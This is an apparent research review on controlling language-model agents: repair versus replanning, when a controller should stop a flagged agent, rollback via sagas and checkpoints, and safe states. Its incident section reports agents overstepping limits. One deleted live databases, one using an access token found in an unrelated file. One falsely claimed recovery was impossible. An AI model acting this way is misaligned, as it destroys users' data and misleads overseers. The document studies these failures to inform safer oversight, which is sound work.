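Tewari warns that developers who want agents to keep to their plans will have to penalize changes explicitly, because language models can write new plans with little effort. If replanning took no effort, a controller with no penalty on changes would replan after nearly every disturbance. Each new plan might be slightly better for the task, but everyone around the agent would have to keep readjusting. With effortless replanning, the penalty needed to justify repairing the average serial break rises from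 0.13 to 0.28.

The penalty for changing a plan should reflect how much of the plan changes. If a manager rereads the whole plan after any change, the review takes the same effort after a repair as after replanning, so it is no reason to prefer repair.

### Keeping a degraded plan, and when to rebuild it

Leaving a damaged plan alone may also be the agent's best choice. Suppose the lookup service for consent dates slows down, adding a minute to each of the ten remaining batches. If a faster plan would take 15 minutes to write and approve, the agent should accept the ten-minute delay, even though it would never have chosen the slow service at the start.

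Proposition 4 covers a series of disruptions like this one. If every revision has some fixed cost, there is a range of small problems that the agent should tolerate. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis, borrowing a term from economics for firms that keep running an investment they wouldn't make today. A two-period version shows how it works. Let θ (theta) be the cost of running the degraded plan for one period, κ (kappa) the cost of revising it, and p the chance that a new disruption will damage the plan in the next period whatever the agent does now. Keeping the degraded plan is better when:

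θ × (2 − p) ≤ κ

If a degraded plan loses five minutes in each of two periods and revising it takes eight minutes, the agent should revise when no further disruption is likely, because revising avoids a ten-minute delay. If there is a 50% chance of another disruption, which could damage the new plan too, the expected saving falls to 7.5 minutes and the agent should carry on with the degraded plan. Tewari proves this effect only for two periods. In computer solutions of the model with more periods, more frequent disruptions widened the range of problems the agent should tolerate in 22 of 25 randomly chosen cases.

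Each repair leaves the plan more awkward to run and adjust, much as quick fixes do in software. Tewari calls this patch debt. A repair may take less work than a rebuild today, but the agent has to deal with the added awkwardness until it rebuilds the plan.

For example, suppose that a repair takes 10 minutes, a rebuild takes 60, and each repair adds four minutes of extra work to every interval between disruptions until the next rebuild. An agent that rebuilds every time spends 60 minutes per disruption. If it makes four repairs and rebuilds at the fifth disruption, the average is 28 minutes, including the extra work. With nine repairs before each rebuild, the average rises to 33. These numbers are invented, but they match Tewari's result that the preference for repair weakens with every repair. The agent will eventually rebuild if the extra work grows large enough. If the extra work levels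 off at a low amount, repairing every time can be best.

A controller can apply this by limiting the number of repairs allowed since the last full plan. That number is only a rough measure of the debt, because a good repair may reduce the debt by tidying up earlier patches.

### What the assumptions contribute

The threshold rule follows largely from the model's assumptions. Tewari assumes that the cost of repair rises steadily with depth and that, once lost quality is included, repairing a completely broken plan costs at least as much as starting again. There must then be a crossing point, unless a high stability price makes repair better at every depth. The location of the crossing point depends on the parameters. Tewari chose their baseline values for illustration and fitted none of them to data, so the figures of 0.32, 0.47 and 0.65 show how the rule works but shouldn't be used in a real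 controller.

Tewari checked the propositions with a separate program, running 1.6 million evaluations on randomly generated cases, and found no violations. The checks support the mathematics but can't show whether repair costs behave this way in real agents.

The thresholds are sensitive to the cost of a small repair, which is close to zero in the baseline. But a language model may have to read the whole plan to change one step, so its repairs may take about as much work at any depth. If every repair had a cost of 3, the same as a new plan, the threshold at a stability price of zero would fall from 0.32 to zero. Repair would then be worthwhile only for the sake of the people who rely on the plan.

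Depth can also overstate the damage. The model counts every step that depends on a broken one, but some of those steps may still work if the broken one is replaced. If another service supplies the same consent dates in the same format, the later steps can run unchanged. Tewari therefore treats effective depth as an upper limit on the damage. A controller that searched for substitutes before measuring depth would replan less often.

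An extension of the model allows for repairs that fail. If the agent replans after a failed repair, it loses only the effort of the attempt. For the average break in the five chains, a repair is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 17%, assuming a stability price of zero and replanning that always works. This holds only if the agent notices the failed repair before it does any harm.

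### Repair and replanning in travel plans

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*. They cancelled flights, hotels or attractions in finished travel itineraries. In 500 cases they cancelled one booking, and in 125 of these no itinerary could still meet the traveller's requirements. In another 200 cases, all solvable, they cancelled two or three bookings at once. A successful itinerary had to avoid the cancelled bookings and meet the original requirements, including the budget and timing.

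They compared three systems. In the replanning system, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements and a mathematical solver builds a new itinerary without trying to preserve the old one. The second, IPyHOPPER, repairs the old itinerary without a language model. It treats the trip as a hierarchy of tasks, replaces the smallest task that contains the broken booking, and tries a larger one if that fails. The third system asks a language model to add, replace or delete individual items.

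The table gives the results of each system with its most successful language model. The preserved share is the average across successful repairs.

| System | Success, one cancellation | Plan preserved | Success, several cancellations | Plan preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |

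After one cancellation, replanning and IPyHOPPER were equally successful, but replanning made 6.6 changes on average and IPyHOPPER made one, so repair is the better choice for preserving existing bookings. After several cancellations, replanning succeeded slightly more often, as Tewari's model would predict for deeper damage. It lost this advantage with the weaker language models DeepSeek and Qwen, succeeding in 85.5% and 84.0% of these cases respectively. Yuan and colleagues concluded that no method was best on every measure.

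The comparison is weak evidence for a threshold. Tewari placed the results on a chart of the model by judgement, without measuring the depth of damage in any itinerary. After several cancellations, replanning solved eight more of the 200 cases than IPyHOPPER did. Replanning alone solved 19 cases and IPyHOPPER alone solved 11, so the lead could be due to chance. IPyHOPPER also reached the five-minute time limit in 12 cases, more than the gap of eight, although it usually finished in about two seconds.

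At least one of the two methods, IPyHOPPER or replanning, solved 373 of the 375 solvable cases with one cancellation and 197 of the 200 with several, which is a reason to try both. A controller could start with repair, limit it to perhaps 10 seconds, and replan if it fails. Yuan and colleagues didn't test that combination, and it would work only if the controller could check the repaired itinerary as reliably as the benchmark did.

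Making a small repair to a plan can take more computation than replanning. After one cancellation, the local-editing system used 17 to 24 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as replanning with the same model, and after several it used 32 to 42 times as many. Part of the reason is that the developers had already programmed the travel rules into the solver, so the language model had little to do when replanning. A developer should measure the computation needed for both repair and replanning.

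### What makes repair slow or fast

IPyHOPPER's running time depends heavily on how it searches. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tests it against two other programs that repair hierarchical plans. SHOPFIXER records which steps depend on which, so it can find later steps that will fail and go straight to the part of the plan that needs changing. REWRITE plans again from the beginning, but its new plan must start with exactly the actions the agent has already carried out.

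Zaidins and colleagues used 20 problems about planetary rovers, 20 about satellites and 30 about filling factory orders. They ran each problem 50 times with one random disturbance, such as a camera losing its calibration, and stopped any run that reached 300 seconds.

IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on the easier problems. It keeps few records and, after a failure, works back through its earlier choices one by one, which became slow on some of the harder problems. On the last rover problem, it found a repair in 36% of runs, while SHOPFIXER found one in every run. On one of the hardest factory problems, IPyHOPPER succeeded in 72% of runs and the other two in all of them. Keeping a record of dependencies therefore adds work when a plan is simple but helps repair a complicated one. A controller needs the same record to calculate effective depth.

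REWRITE was usually the slowest because it had to work out the finished part of the plan again. Zaidins and colleagues wrote their own version of it and caution that it wasn't tuned for speed. They didn't test ordinary replanning, so the experiment shows how much repair methods differ but not when to stop repairing.

In Tewari's model, repair becomes more favorable relative to replanning as plans get larger, if the effort of replanning grows at least as fast as the effort of repair. Fox and colleagues saw the same trend in their experiments. The results for IPyHOPPER suggest that this depends on the repair program finding the damaged region efficiently, since otherwise the search can take longer than writing a new plan.

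### When a tool stops working

Language-model agents often have to revise their plans because a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models do this. They wrote 400 tasks that used simulated tools, such as flight booking or currency conversion. Each task ran once normally and once with each of four faults. A fault was either temporary or permanent, and it either produced an error message or silently returned false data, such as a negative stock count.

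The right response was to retry after a temporary fault and, after a permanent one, to switch to a different tool or stop if there was none. The table shows the average share of faults that agents recovered from when their instructions warned them that tools could fail and explained what to do.

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent false data | 28% | 18% |

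Agents were good at repeating a step but much worse at changing the plan or recognising that they should stop. When faults were silent, they often trusted the false data and carried on without considering repair or replanning. Tewari's basic model leaves out both difficulties because it assumes that the agent knows the plan is broken and can carry out the best response.

Across the four faults, the warning itself raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed from 22% to 42%, compared with 77% when there was no fault. Larger models recovered more often, but recovery improved slowly with size. Among the open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 4.9 percentage points in recovery, compared with 17.9 points on tasks without faults. Stronger models have come out since, and their recovery rates may be higher.

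The shape of the plan also mattered. Agents recovered most often when a single step had a direct substitute, and less often in a serial plan with no alternatives. This fits Tewari's point that a substitute reduces the real damage. Recovery was worse in plans with many branches, which seems to contradict the idea that independent chains make repair easier. However, those plans were also longer, at 11 tool calls on average against about six, and could contain a fault in more than one branch. Zhu and colleagues measured whether agents recovered and didn't compare repair with replanning, so the result doesn't settle the question.

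*Bench2Robust (2026)* points out that if a test injects faults at random, an agent may reasonably retry a tool and still fail because the fault happens to persist. Its tests therefore fix in advance whether a retry will work, whether only another tool will, or whether nothing will and the agent should pass the task to someone else. A company could use the same method to find which of these choices its agent gets wrong.

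### Deciding to give up

A controller may give up because no plan can reach the goal or because the goal isn't worth what any plan would require. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their systems could recognise the first situation. In the 125 impossible cases, the traveller required a hotel that was no longer available, and the right answer was to report the conflict. IPyHOPPER did so in every case, as did replanning with Gemini. Replanning with DeepSeek did so in only 68% of cases, and local editing with Qwen in 48%. All 125 cases involved the same kind of conflict, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a system can recognise impossible tasks in general.

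A failed search is weak evidence that the goal is out of reach. The program may have run out of time, or its definition of a repair may be too narrow. In Zaidins and colleagues' satellite problems, REWRITE failed to find a repair in roughly 15% to 40% of runs, while the other two programs repaired the plan every time. None of REWRITE's failures was a timeout, because it had proved that no repair existed under its own rules. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration just before taking an image. REWRITE could accept only plans that its library of methods could have produced from the start, and none of those calibrated an instrument twice in a row. The other programs recalibrated the instrument.

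Before giving up for this reason, a controller should therefore try a different method, such as replanning after a repair fails. It should also ask whoever set the task whether a requirement can change. The traveller may accept another hotel, but the agent shouldn't decide that on its own.

For the second reason, the controller needs a realistic value for giving up. Tewari's model makes giving up look better as the stability price rises, because the price applies to every action that replanning changes but not to giving up. But abandoning the database move would also disrupt the plans of the finance team and the second agent. If the company counted all 30 cancelled steps as changes at the same price, giving up would be worth 30 − 30σ. Replanning is worth 37 − 24σ, which is higher at any price. So giving up beats replanning above a price of 0.29 only if people can do without the plan more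 easily than they can adapt to a new one. That may be true when an employee takes over and follows the original schedule.

The value of giving up also depends on the state in which the agent leaves its work. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, nobody had begun the trip, so an abandoned itinerary left nothing to clean up. The company that gives up on its database move after step 10 still has customer records split between two databases, and someone has to bring them back together.

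## What it costs to stop midway, and what it costs to go on

One drawback of stopping midway is having to clean up a half-finished task, whether the company has given up on the goal or the controller has only halted the agent because of a flag. But if the agent really has diverged and is allowed to go on, it may do more harm with every step. The better choice depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how far the task has got.

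### Comparing the two costs

Let p be the chance that the agent has really diverged, and H the harm that its remaining steps would do if it has. The expected harm from going on is p × H. Harm that the agent has already done doesn't count, because it is the same whatever the controller chooses.

Stopping has a cost, S, even when the flag is a false alarm. Someone has to clean up the half-finished state, redo lost work and restart the task. People who were relying on the result also suffer, as drivers do when a robotaxi stops in the lane ahead of them. The controller should stop the agent when:

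p × H > S

Dividing both sides by H gives S / H, the break-even chance that the flag is right. If stopping loses 15 hours of work (S) and a diverged agent would do harm equal to 60 hours of work (H), the controller should stop whenever the flag is more than 25% likely to be right.

As a task advances, the harm from going on if the flag is right (H) usually falls because fewer harmful steps remain. The harm from stopping (S) usually rises because more of the work is half done and more people rely on it. After the point of no return, stopping is worse than finishing. This point comes earlier for a doubtful flag than for a reliable one, since a low probability that the flag is right (p) reduces the expected harm from going on. Once S is larger than H, even a flag that is certain to be right doesn't justify stopping.

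### Three moments in the database move

Suppose the agent copies customer records in batches, switches the company's customers to the new system, and then connects that system to the warehouse and invoicing. The controller has blocked the agent from deleting the old records. A monitor raises a flag that has a 30% chance of being right. The figures in the table are invented and show hours of staff time.

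| Moment | Clean-up | Lost work and restart | Harm to others | Cost of stopping (S) | Harm if diverged (H) | Expected cost of going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first write | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Halfway through copying | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 60 | 18 |
| Just after the switch | 12 | 3 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 6 |

Before the agent writes anything, there is nothing to clean up, so the controller should stop it for any flag with more than a 1% chance of being right. Stopping halfway through copying leaves employees having to look for each customer in two databases. If the flag is right, stopping is still slightly better than going on, but a flag with a 20% chance of being right wouldn't justify it.

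Just after the switch, customers are placing orders that can't reach the warehouse until the agent connects it. Stopping the agent then would do 30 hours of harm, more than the 20 hours a diverged agent would do by finishing. The move has therefore passed its point of no return, even if the agent has certainly diverged.

This result depends on blocking deletions. If the agent could still delete the old records, H might be 220 hours instead of 20, and the expected loss from going on would be 66 hours. The controller would then have to stop the agent and leave the orders stranded, unless it blocked only the deletion.

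The controller can also choose a better moment to stop the agent. Suppose the agent is a minute from the end of a batch. Finishing it might add an hour of harm if the agent has diverged, or 0.3 hours on average, allowing for the chance that it hasn't. A half-written batch might take three hours to sort out, so the controller should let the agent finish the batch and then stop it. Builders of industrial machinery make a similar distinction between cutting the power at once and first bringing the machine to a controlled stop.

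### What a pause costs

Asking a person is a third choice, but the task stays half finished until they answer. The loss from waiting is the length of the wait multiplied by the loss per minute.

Before the first write, nobody is waiting for the agent, so a pause does almost no harm. Suppose that halfway through copying, each minute of pause wastes three minutes of staff time because employees have to search both databases. After the switch, each minute might create 30 minutes of work on stranded orders.

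Asking a person can help the controller avoid a mistake. If the answer is always right, the controller loses time by stopping only when the agent has really diverged. Halfway through copying, the loss is 15 hours in 30% of cases, or 4.5 hours on average. The next table shows the hours lost if the person takes 20 minutes to reply.

| Moment | Best choice without an answer | Expected cost with a correct answer | Cost of the pause | Better choice |
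|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first write | Stop: 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Ask |
| Halfway through copying | Stop: 15 | 4.5 | 1 | Ask |
| Just after the switch | Go on: 6 | 6 | 10 | Go on |

Halfway through copying, the answer saves 10.5 hours, so it is worth waiting up to 3.5 hours for it. If no answer has come by then, the controller should stop the agent. After the switch, the answer saves nothing because the agent should finish in either case, and the pause alone would do more harm than going on. The answer would save less if the person giving it approved nearly every request without looking closely.

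### Why pilots normally continue after V1

Pilots make the same comparison on every takeoff, with only seconds to decide. As an aircraft accelerates, it needs more distance to stop and has less runway left. V1 is the speed at which the better choice changes from stopping to continuing.

Under the US definition, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as applying the brakes, and still stop within the planned distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue the takeoff after an engine failure and still reach the required height in time.

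V1 has to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so a pilot who only starts to think about the problem at V1 is too late. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*14 CFR § 25.107*, 2013), V1 can't be lower than the speed at which the engine is assumed to fail plus the speed the aircraft gains before the pilot begins to stop it. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the planned stopping distance also includes two seconds of travel at V1. For a V1 of 141 knots, that adds about 145 metres.

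After V1, a crew with a failed engine normally continues the takeoff. The aircraft can climb without that engine, but it may run off the end of the runway if the crew tries to stop. The crew tries to stop only if the aircraft is unsafe to fly, for example because several engines have failed or the nose won't lift.

The list of problems that justify stopping also shrinks as the aircraft speeds up. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (Van Es, 2010) describes a common policy in which the crew stops for any fault or warning up to about 80 or 100 knots. Between that speed and V1, the crew stops only for an engine failure or a problem that affects safe handling.

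Most modern aircraft also suppress many warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board told regulators in a letter that, in older aircraft, false or minor warnings near V1 had led crews to reject takeoffs that ended in accidents or incidents (NTSB, 1990). A monitor for an agent could likewise hold back minor flags during the steps when stopping would do the most harm.

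### What happened when crews stopped too late

Van Es studied 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. The share for all late stops is probably lower, because the study left out those that ended without serious trouble. In a later case, at Gatwick in June 2024, a first officer pulled back the thrust levers by mistake at the V1 call. The aircraft stopped about 700 metres before the end of the runway, though with a brake fire, according to an account Masson quotes in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*.

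With hindsight, van Es judged that 51% of the decisions to reject a takeoff in the years up to 1993 were wrong, and 44% of those in the years after. Van Es could not classify another 16% and 24%, respectively. Most of the pilots believed at the time that they were right. Many had to interpret a loud bang or violent vibration, and some took a burst tyre for a sign that the aircraft couldn't fly. At Frankfurt in 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 saw two buzzards just before a bang and thought that both left engines were damaged, but only one had taken in a bird. The captain rejected the takeoff at 177 knots and had to steer off the runway onto soft ground.

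ICAO's training presentation *Takeoff Safety* gives similar figures for 97 accidents and incidents. Crews could have avoided 52% of them by continuing the takeoff. Only 2% of rejected takeoffs begin above 120 knots, but they account for most of the overrun accidents.

Taking longer to decide whether to stop makes the outcome worse. An aircraft typically gains 3 to 6 knots every second during takeoff, so three seconds of assessment add 9 to 18 knots. In 11% of van Es's cases from 1994 onwards, the crew decided before V1 to stop but didn't act until after it. In one simulator study, pilots' average response time fell as speed increased but rose again close to V1, when a delay does the most damage.

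Stopping late can still be right if finishing is impossible. In March 2017, an MD-83 taking off from Willow Run airport near Detroit failed to lift its nose. The captain rejected the takeoff about 12 seconds after the V1 call, at around 160 knots. Lacagnina (2019), in *Exception to the Rule*, calls this the right decision. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but all 116 people aboard survived (Code7700). Continuing after V1 is the better choice only because the aircraft can normally fly. Similarly, a controller shouldn't let an agent continue a task if the remaining steps can't work.

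The aviation rule also leaves the crew little to work out during takeoff, because they know V1 before the aircraft starts to roll. A developer could similarly mark the point of no return in an agent's plan and subtract the controller's reaction time. If the controller takes 20 seconds to halt an agent that completes a step every five seconds, it must receive a flag at least four steps before that point.

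### How checkpoints, transactions and sagas make stopping cheaper

A crew can't lengthen the runway during takeoff, but a developer can prepare an agent's task so that stopping does less damage.

The simplest preparation is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state. An agent that rolls back to its last checkpoint loses only the work done since then. But the copy has to be complete. Some coding agents restore their files but not their running programs, so those programs still have the discarded file contents in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves and restores both within milliseconds.

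An atomic transaction goes further by grouping several changes so that either all take effect or none do. If the agent stops halfway through, the database discards the unfinished changes, leaving nothing to clean up. But the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. If the whole customer move were one transaction, employees might be unable to update a record for hours.

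Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a way around this problem. A saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect and releases its locks before the next begins. Every step except the last has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Either the saga finishes, or the system offsets the completed steps in reverse order. If a saga has booked two flights and cannot book a third, the system cancels the second booking and then the first.

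Compensation doesn't necessarily return the database to its earlier state. If the first flight had 40 reservations before the saga and 41 after it, the system has to subtract one from the current number rather than write 40 back, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. In the database move, compensating for a batch means removing its records from the new database while keeping any changes employees have since made to them.

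Garcia-Molina and Salem call this backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system instead carries on from a save-point, a checkpoint between steps. The two can work together. If a saga has a save-point after T2 and fails during T4, the system discards the unfinished T4, runs C3 to offset T3, and restarts from T3. A saga that can always go forward needs no compensating transactions, but every step must eventually succeed if the system retries it enough times. Calculating the interest on a bank's accounts meets this condition.

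A compensating transaction can itself fail, for instance because of a programming error. The system can then try an alternative version of it or wait for a person to fix it. The saga holds no locks during the wait, so other work can continue and the delay does less harm.

If a saga's compensating transactions cut the clean-up halfway through copying from 8 hours to 1, stopping there would lose 8 hours instead of 15, and the break-even chance would fall from 25% to 13%. The controller could then act on weaker flags, and the point of no return would come later.

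### Sagas for language-model agents

A developer can write compensating transactions in advance for a fixed sequence of steps. Language-model agents often choose their next step as they go, so the developer can't foresee every sequence that might need undoing.

SagaLLM, an early adaptation, has a language model write both the plan and the compensating actions that undo its steps. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that the model may choose the wrong compensation or pass it the wrong details, and that an unexpected fault can start an expensive loop of replanning. Their system, RAC, uses ordinary code to run the rollback. It logs every tool call and keeps a list that pairs actions with their compensations, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight".

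Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. RAC retries the booking if the fault looks temporary, then queries a language model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, cancels the hotel and the flight, and reports the cancellations to the agent. On complex problems from two sets of tests, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both running time and token use than recovery led by a language model.

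A serious weakness of RAC is that when it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no lasting effects. This is reasonable for a search tool but wrong for a tool that sends email, so a developer would need to check every tool that has no listed compensating action.

Keeping the rollback outside the agent matters because an agent that has misunderstood the system's state is poorly equipped to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a July 2025 case in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and its attempts to move the files destroyed them one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

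*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which a separate agent keeps a list of completed actions and is responsible for undoing them. STRATUS divides its work into short transactions and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each one, so it repeatedly chooses whether to stop or go on during a task.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

Refunds and cancellations often undo an action only partly, for example by leaving a fee. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as sending an email that someone has since read or a robot colliding with something.

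The alternative is to delay these actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be reversed or postponed. In the paper's example, an agent books a holiday and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, but it queues the email and notifies the agent that the message is waiting. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

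Mohammadi and colleagues tested the recovery part of Atomix on 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects, compared with 53% when the system restored a checkpoint and replayed the work, a difference of one task. With the other methods, including ordinary sagas, it completed between 0% and 7%. The fault rate was far higher than most companies would see, so these figures compare the methods under stress and don't estimate how often they would fail in normal use.

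In a separate test of irreversible actions, Atomix blocked all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. Checkpoints can't offer this protection because they restore the agent's memory but can't recall a sent message. However, Atomix depends on developers labelling each action correctly. And if it books a hotel room and later cancels, the hotel can still see the reservation in the meantime.

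A failed tool call may still have taken effect. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains why a controller can't make a retry safe just by keeping its own record of the call. If the call was a payment request, for example, only the bank can recognise the repeat and ignore it. The controller needs to check with the outside system before compensating or retrying.

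*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires an agent's rules to explicitly authorise any action that has no compensating action. It also points out that undoing one agent's work can disrupt another's when several agents have changed the same system. Few developers seem to have built a way to undo an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

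### When agents deleted live data

Two well-documented incidents show what happens when an agent can reach a point of no return in a single step.

The Replit agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 was working for SaaStr, a company that runs a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr's account, the instructions to freeze changes included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent was connected to the live database because Replit then used the same database for development and for customers. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

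The agent then falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr recovered the data, but says the claim nearly prevented the recovery. A controller should therefore get its estimate of S from the system that holds the backups, since an agent's mistaken report could make recovery look hopeless. Within 72 hours, Replit announced separate databases for development and live use, and a one-click restore.

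The second incident took nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

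The deletion also erased the backups PocketOS relied on, which were in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

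Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side. Railway keeps separate backups at another site for disasters. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

No person could have answered a request for help during those nine seconds, and a monitor that read the agent's actions afterwards would have been too late. A controller had to stop the command before it ran. Pausing then would have delayed routine work by a few minutes, while going on put the whole business at risk. Crane argues that the systems that carry out destructive commands must provide the protection, because the agent ran one despite written instructions not to.

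Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a delete command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands and to backups. Abdelwahab describes the aim as putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". The delay works only if someone notices the deletion in time. In this case, Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

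## Safe states, kinds of stop and the last moment to switch

Stopping an agent protects people only if it leaves things in a state they can tolerate. In the database move, that was true before the first write but not just after the switch, when customers were placing orders that nobody could ship. Engineers who build trains, aircraft and spacecraft decide before the machine runs what state it should fall back to, how it should get there and how late the fallback can take over.

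### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded operation

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues found that engineers used terms such as "fail-safe" in conflicting ways, and they proposed clearer definitions.

| Type of design | What happens after a fault | Example |
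|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system stops doing its job and goes to a safe state | A train whose brakes close when air pressure falls |
| Fail-operational | The system keeps doing its job at full performance | An aircraft with spare flight-control circuits |
| Fail-degraded | The system keeps doing its job safely but less well | A spacecraft in safe mode |

Air pressure in a pipe along a train holds its brakes off. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the pressure falls and the brakes engage without any sensor or command. Standing still is a safe state for a train in most places, though not in a burning tunnel. A developer can give a software agent a similar safeguard by making its access keys expire after a minute unless the controller renews them. If the controller crashes, the agent loses access even if nobody notices.

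An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its flight controls must keep working after a fault. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes the flight-control computer of older F-16 fighters, which has four parallel branches, each with its own circuits and power supply. If one branch fails, the others can keep the aircraft under control.

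A spacecraft far from Earth can't stop either, but it can reduce its activity. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes how its Jet Propulsion Laboratory handles this. After a fault, the onboard software cancels the normal sequence of commands and switches off equipment that the spacecraft doesn't need to survive. The spacecraft stays in contact with Earth and does no science. It must be able to hold this state, called safe mode, for about two weeks, so that engineers have time to find the fault. If the aims of safe mode conflict, protecting the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then sending data. Receiving commands ranks above sending data because engineers can still repair a spacecraft that receives commands but can't reply.

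Whether a response is fail-safe depends on which system you look at. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car that steers with two electric motors. If one develops a fault, a safety mechanism makes it go slack, which is a safe state for the motor. The car is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the required force, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but still enough to drive safely. If it supplies too little, the car is unsafe, even though the faulty motor is in its safe state. In the same way, killing the agent just after the database switch puts the agent, but not the company, in a safe state.

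These labels also apply only to the faults the designers considered. A single combination of faults they overlooked can make a "fail-safe" system unsafe.

### When there is no safe state to fall back to

A fallback needs a safe state, but sometimes the system can't reach one in time. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines the vocabulary of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in vehicles. It uses the term "emergency operation" for a temporary mode that keeps people safe until the vehicle reaches a safe state. Engineers limit how long this mode can last, because a risk that is acceptable briefly may not be acceptable for longer.

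The company could prepare an emergency mode for the period just after the database switch. If the controller stops the agent before it connects the warehouse, employees could forward new orders by hand until someone connects it. This would work only as long as they could keep up with the orders.

Occasionally, finishing the task is the only way to reach a safe state. In 2013, NASA's LADEE probe had a 20-minute window to fire its engine and enter lunar orbit with enough propellant left for its work. Missing the window would probably have ended the mission. The probe's usual automatic response to a fault would have delayed or prevented the burn, so its operators disabled most of these responses for that period. They also planned what to do if a component failed, the computer restarted, the probe entered safe mode by accident or the engine stopped early. Because the probe was out of contact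 for about an hour before the burn, they had only minutes to deal with anything that had gone wrong.

NASA's guide makes this a general rule. During a critical event such as orbit insertion, completing the event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines critical events as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals, and describes them as especially important when they commit the spacecraft to something irreversible.

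The rule also changes how operators treat false alarms. Outside critical events, the guide requires that entering safe mode by mistake not endanger the mission. During a critical event, this is only a goal, and operators may disable individual responses. If a faulty sensor could trigger a severe response, such as cancelling a critical sequence, the guide requires two independent detections at the same time.

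A response that suits one situation can cause harm in another. After NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, engineers simulated a suspected propellant leak. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response* (1994), the leak would have set the spacecraft spinning, and its fault protection would then have blocked the actions needed to steady it.

An agent's controller therefore needs to know which parts of the task are critical events. People should mark them before the task starts. If the agent could mark its own steps as critical, a diverged agent could turn off the fallback just when the controller needed it.

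### Three kinds of stop

If a safe state exists, there may be several ways to reach it. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to a robot arm, and the table adds the closest equivalent for a software agent.

| Category | Machine | Software agent | Main risk for the agent's task |
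|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the process | Work left half done |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Finish the current transaction, then revoke access | More harm before the stop |
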